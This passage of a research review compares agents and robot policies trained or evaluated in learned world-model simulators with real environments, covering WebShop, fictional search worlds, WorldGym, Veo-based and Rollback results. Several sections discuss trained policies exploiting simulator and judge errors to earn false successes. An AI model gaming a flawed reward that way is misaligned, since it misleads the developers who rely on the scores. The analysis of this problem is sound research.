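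2. The model learns from 7,094 examples to reason about what the environment will do before it writes the response.
3. The model trains with reinforcement learning. A language model's ratings provide 90% of the reward, and programs that check for correct answers provide the rest.

This training raised the smaller model's score on AgentWorldBench, the project's benchmark of single predictions, from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7. The benchmark's steps and the training recordings come from different data sources. For each text episode, the researchers selected the first step, the last step and three random steps in between, then kept half of the resulting examples.

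The researchers also used the larger model to train agents. In one experiment, they generated 4,000 simulated environments from a few recordings of OpenClaw, an assistant that handles tasks such as email and scheduling. An agent trained in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, was the simulator instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8 on the same benchmarks. Qwen3.6-Plus also scored lower on AgentWorldBench, at 50.8. The simulator with better single predictions was therefore also better for training, although two simulators are too few to establish a trend.

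Training in the simulator did not always help. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools, an agent's score fell slightly from 32.4 to 31.5 after ordinary simulator training. It rose to 36.1 when the researchers gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, which specified the hidden state of the environment, the result required for success, and when to produce errors or withhold information. On MCPMark, another tool benchmark, the agent improved from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them.

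For web search, the researchers had the model simulate about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as smartphone sales in 2029. The researchers derived questions and correct answers from these facts. The agent couldn't answer from memory, so it had to search. The simulator also left full answers out of the search results, so that the agent had to open the pages.

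After training in the fictional worlds, a 35-billion-parameter agent's score for finding individual facts on the real web rose from 34.0 to 50.3. When trained with a live search engine instead, the same agent reached 45.6. The live search results often contained enough information, so the agent trained on them learned to open fewer pages, down from 2.5 per task to 1.5. The agent trained in the fictional worlds opened 4.0. This comparison shows that deliberately difficult practice can be better than ordinary real practice. It doesn't test whether an accurate copy of a search engine can replace the original, because the fictional worlds were not meant to be accurate copies.

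Simia, from November 2025, uses an existing language model without training it as a simulator. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the available tools, the history and one sample episode. It then produced the tools' responses and judged at the end whether the agent had succeeded. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, first learned from synthetic examples. It then practised on office tasks that used one application, and the test tasks required two or three:

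| Practice | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None after the synthetic examples | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real office environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated by o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that error messages from o4-mini, the simulator, were more helpful than the real environment's. In their example, the real environment returned only a fixed failure message when the agent tried to schedule a meeting. The simulator's message was less faithful but taught the agent more, because it gave the reason for the failure, an overlap with a lunch break. The agent then corrected the mistake.

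However, the lead over real practice is small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 51 two-application tasks, which would mean a difference of only two tasks on that test. On customer service tasks, simulated practice raised the same agent's average from 40.1% to 42.8%, but Li and colleagues did not compare this with real practice.

### Why the results differ

The three projects compared simulated and real practice under very different conditions:

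| | Mao and colleagues | *Qwen-AgentWorld*, search | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | Existing shop | Fictional worlds | Office software |
| Basis for judging success | World model's prediction | Answers known in advance | o4-mini's judgement |
| Real data behind the simulator | 70,000 shopping episodes | Over 10 million recordings across seven kinds of environment | One sample episode in the prompt |
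| Result after simulated practice | 56.5% | 50.3 | 64.7% and 34.5% |
| Result after real practice | 63.5% | 45.6 | 60.8% and 28.6% |

The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. Success in WebShop depends on what a particular shop sells and which options satisfy a request, so an agent learns something false from an invented product or a wrongly approved purchase. But an agent can learn web search skills, such as rewording a query or comparing sources, from invented facts as long as those facts are consistent.

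The source of the reward may matter too. In the fictional worlds, the correct answers were fixed before the agent began, so a persuasive wrong answer could not count as correct just because the world model accepted it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini also judged success without an answer key and its agent still did well. The amount of real data doesn't explain the results either, since Simia used the least and its agent still did better than one trained in the real environment.

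Another possible reason is the length of training. The search comparison covers the first 60 training steps, and Simia's agents trained for 64. In WebShop, the agent trained in the model was 3.5 points behind after 60 updates (48.5% against 52.0%) and 24.5 points behind after 90. A training step involves different amounts of practice in each project, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. Still, a short comparison could end before a policy has learned to exploit the simulator. Neither *Qwen-AgentWorld* nor Li and colleagues report replaying simulated attempts from successive stages of training, which would show whether false successes were becoming more common.

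## Robot policies scored in a learned simulator and on real robots

Developers also use learned simulators to score robot policies without slow, costly real trials. For manipulation, the simulator is usually a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements.

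### One evaluation from first frame to score

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, describe an early system of this kind, now called WorldGym. Suppose a developer uses it to find out how often a policy puts a carrot in a bowl. One episode runs as follows:

1. The video model receives a photograph of the real table as its first frame.
2. The policy reads the frame and the instruction, and returns its next few movements.
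3. The video model generates the frames that should follow.
4. The policy reads the generated frames and chooses again, until the episode reaches its time limit.
5. A vision-language model looks at some of the frames and decides whether the carrot is in the bowl.

The developer repeats this from other photographs, and the share of successes is the policy's predicted success rate.

Observation errors can start with the first frame, because a photograph doesn't show how slippery the carrot is or what lies behind the bowl. The model can also introduce errors whenever it generates frames. If the gripper closes beside the carrot but the generated carrot rises with it, all the policy's later choices depend on a grasp that never happened.

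Many policies also need the arm's joint positions, which a picture shows only roughly. *WoVR+* assumes that the joints reach the positions the policy commands. On two unfamiliar tasks, this assumption was more accurate over 200 steps than three learned predictors. But if an object blocked the arm, the policy's input would still show the arm at its target.

Reward errors can come from the judge. In a rerun of a WorldGym test, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and gave it only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each episode, so it could miss a collision that happened between those frames. *World-Gymnast* (2026) collects five judgments per episode and takes the majority. If each judgment were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if the video shows a carrot in the bowl when a real gripper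 would have missed it, all five judgments will probably be wrong.

Errors in the ending depend on how the episode stops. With a fixed time limit, a policy that needs one more second to finish counts as a failure. For training, *WoVR+* instead ends an episode at the first detected success, as World-Env's judge does. Its judge is an image classifier that looks at each moment separately, and one positive result makes the whole episode a success. If such a classifier wrongly detected success in 0.1% of frames, with independent errors, about 23% of failed 256-frame episodes would count as successes.

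### How much six points establish

The Pearson correlation of 0.97 in *WoVR+* comes from only six pairs of success rates, for two policies on three tasks. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Each episode in the model started from the first images of a real episode. The rank correlation was 0.94, which with six points and no ties means that the model's ranking matched the real one except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

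The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.97 from six points is 0.74 to 0.997. This assumes the points are independent, but they share tasks and policies. Each point is also uncertain. *WoVR+* measures each success rate in 120 trials, which gives a rate of 50% a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In an example from NVIDIA, a 90% success rate measured in 70 trials has a 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%.

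Differences between tasks can also produce most of a correlation. Suppose two policies succeed in 20% and 26% of attempts at a hard task, 50% and 56% at a medium one, and 80% and 86% at an easy one. A model that swaps the two rates on every task still has a correlation of 0.97 with the real results, although it ranks the worse policy higher each time. Its rank correlation would be 0.83, so the 0.94 in *WoVR+* allows at most one such reversal. Still, *WoVR+* has only three comparisons, one per task, that test whether the model can identify the better of two policies.

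Because the episodes had matching starts, the researchers could also have counted false successes and false failures separately. *WoVR+* reports only the correlations between the totals, in which the two kinds of error can cancel. The researchers trained their six-task robot model on 120 real episodes per task, and the paper doesn't specify whether the comparison used different episodes. The agreement might be lower on episodes the model had never seen.

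### Good rankings with wrong success rates

Simulated success rates can correlate highly with real ones even when every simulated rate is too high. Suppose the generated video is perfect and the judge recognises every success, but it also counts 30% of failures as successes. Policies with real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% would then score 44%, 58% and 72%. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct, but a developer who requires a 50% success rate would wrongly approve the second policy.

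Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, found an error in the opposite direction, with predicted success rates lower than the real ones. They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to run eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five two-armed tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The model still ranked the eight policies accurately. People scored the videos, so a faulty automatic judge can't explain the low predictions, but poor simulation of contact or the eight-second limit on each episode might.

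They measured the ranking with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 30%, 50% and 55% of the time and the model swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.03. Lowering every prediction by 20 percentage points would not change the MMRV.

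The same study tested whether the model could predict which changes to a scene hurt a policy most. An image editor changed the first frame by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo then filled in the views from the other three cameras, and the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt most, then the cloth, then the toys. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but the predicted success rates were again too low.

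WorldGym's errors went in both directions. Quevedo and colleagues first compared it with LIBERO, whose physics simulator served as the real environment. They ran the policy OpenVLA, whose attempts were part of the model's training data, and then the same policy with random noise added to its actions:

| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
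| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, explain little of the shortfall for the familiar policy. On recordings from one group of LIBERO tasks, GPT-4o recognised about 95% of successes, and missing the other 5% would lower a 91% success rate only to about 86%. The rest of the gap must come from the generated frames, or from GPT-4o being less accurate on generated video.

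Quevedo and colleagues point out that the model ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and also the three noisy policies. But the two sets of results together suggest a serious error, which is that the model ranks the policy without noise below the least noisy of the other three. Averaged over the four groups, the policy without noise succeeds about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the model. The least noisy of the three succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the model. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of 15 points on the 50%, so the reversed ranking could be partly chance, but the overestimate of the noisy policy is much too large to be explained that way.

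Papernotes' summary of the later version of *WorldGym* gives a correlation of 0.78 with real-robot results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies, based on 4,188 episodes in the model and RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot results. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.986 for a subset of RoboArena's policies. Runway says its study tests ranking, not absolute success rates. People who scored its videos correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies, and their mistakes were among policies with similar real performance. Developers most need help with these close comparisons, since new versions of a policy often differ only slightly.

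The choice of policies can therefore make agreement between the simulator and real robots look better or worse. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the video. WorldGym's results with added noise are an example of the first problem.

### Replaying failed attempts

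Success rates don't show when the video starts to go wrong. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback*, examined this by replaying a real robot's recorded actions in their video model. They replayed eight failed attempts to pull a wooden block out of a Jenga tower, five times each, in rollouts of 150 to 275 frames. The average pixel error rose by a factor of 1.74, from 6.8 in the first quarter of a rollout to 11.8 in the last.

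The judge, a video classifier trained separately for each task, classified none of the 40 rollouts as successful. If the rollouts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of false rewards would be 7%. Because they come from only eight episodes, the limit could be closer to 31%. The test also contains no successful attempts, so a judge that always reported failure would have passed it. The actions came from recordings, whereas a policy trained in the model could find other actions that produce false successes.

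Luo and colleagues ran a second comparison with tabletop curling, in which the robot and a person slide stones towards a target. They replayed 64 real episodes in the original model and in a version updated with the policy's own attempts. Over a rollout, the pixel error grew by a factor of 1.90 in the original model and 1.38 in the updated one. In one episode, the original model moved a stone from the centre of the target to its edge, which would change the score. The updated model had already trained on these 64 episodes, so its advantage might be smaller on new ones.

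### Policies trained in the model

*WoVR+* also trained a policy in its model and tested it on a real robot. The policy first learned six tasks, including pressing a button, stacking cups and folding a towel, from 100 human demonstrations each. It then trained only in the model, with no new real data. In 20 real trials per task, its total successes rose from 47 to 67 out of 120 (39.2% to 55.8%), and it improved on every task.

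Another experiment used RoboTwin, a physics simulator, as the real environment and compared training in the learned model with training in RoboTwin itself. On a task with a bottle, training in the model raised success from 70.7% to 91.8%. Training directly in RoboTwin reached 94.5% when the researchers let it run until it stopped improving, but only 68.8% when they limited it to a matched number of interactions. Results on a task with a bell followed a similar pattern.

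Longer tasks exposed the model's errors. Packing a phone takes about 700 steps (70 seconds) and has four stages: positioning the box, placing the phone, turning the lid, and closing it. When the model generated the whole task from the first frame, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Objects drifted or vanished along the way. When it started each stage from real images, its estimates were much closer to the real rates. The researchers then trained policies with different starting points and rewards, and tested each one 20 times on the robot:

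| Practice in the model | Phones packed in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Whole task, reward only at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, reward after each stage | 11 |
| Only from the start of the last stage | 10 |
| From each stage, as often as the policy would reach it | 4 |
| From each stage equally often | 15 |

Policies that practised from real images also needed equal practice at each stage to close the lid reliably. The policy that practised each stage as often as it would normally reach it closed the lid in only 4 of the 18 trials that got that far, compared with 15 of 16 with equal practice. A policy's result on the robot therefore depends heavily on how developers use the model, as well as on the model's accuracy.

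In Rollback's training method, the model also starts from real images. It returns to several moments in a real attempt, tries different actions from each, and simulates what follows each action several times. The policy then learns which actions led to more successes. If one action succeeds in two thirds of its continuations and another from the same moment succeeds in one third, the first gets the top label of 5 and the second gets a 3. A false success in any continuation can therefore change what the policy learns about the action that began it.

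Luo and colleagues trained each policy for about eight hours with one robot. The success rates in real trials were:

| Training | Block extraction | Ball tossing | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempts only | 56.0% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary rollouts in the model | 58.7% | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| Rollback, model never updated | 64.7% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| Rollback, model updated | 69.3% | 40.0% | 64.4% |

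On tossing and curling, Rollback started from the policy in the first row. Without updates to the model, it gained only about one percentage point on each task. Updating the model added 13 points on tossing and 12 on curling, which is near the limit of what chance could produce with 90 and 135 trials. On block extraction, the difference was only 7 successes in 150 trials. Results were better with the updated model on all three tasks, but each result appears to come from a single training run.

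### Contact, hidden objects and false successes

Video models tend to predict the arm's movement better than what happens when it touches something. In WorldGym, the generated gripper closely follows commands to move along each axis, but an orange can disappear during a grasp or one object can turn into another. In the Veo-based simulator, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that contact is hard to learn because recordings contain far fewer frames of it than of the arm crossing empty space.

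Hidden objects are a separate problem, which extra cameras can reduce. The Veo-based simulator generates four views together, and *WoVR+* generates three. *WoVR+* also keeps the first frame as an input throughout, so that information about the original scene isn't lost. Neither method can reveal an object that was hidden from every camera at the start.

A contact error is most damaging when it turns a failure into a success. Luo and colleagues give the example of a block that stays upright when it should topple. If the model makes this mistake after a careless movement, training rewards the movement. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ranking policies and training them because a simulator can be good enough for ranking but unsafe for training if a policy can exploit its errors.

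One likely cause is that human demonstrations mostly succeed. They include many grasps that work and few that slip, so a model trained on them may predict that a poor grasp will work. The usual remedy is to add failed attempts to the training data. *WoVR+* trains its robot model on a policy's own attempts, and *Rollback* keeps adding both successes and failures as the policy improves. *Rollback*'s comparison of updated and fixed models supports this approach, but it can't separate the effect of adding failures from the effect of using more recent data.

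*Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that current world models struggle to learn the effects of actions, even when their training data include many failed attempts, because they treat the action as a side input to the video. Its model processes actions, images and words together in one sequence. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested several such design choices in more than 324,000 rollouts with seven world models. It found that how reliably a model evaluates policies depends on its training data, its memory and the way it represents actions.

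False successes matter less when developers use the model to look for failures, because they can check each predicted failure on the robot. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into scenes and searched the videos the model generated for unsafe behaviour. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props. However, this method can't find dangers that the model wrongly shows as harmless successes.
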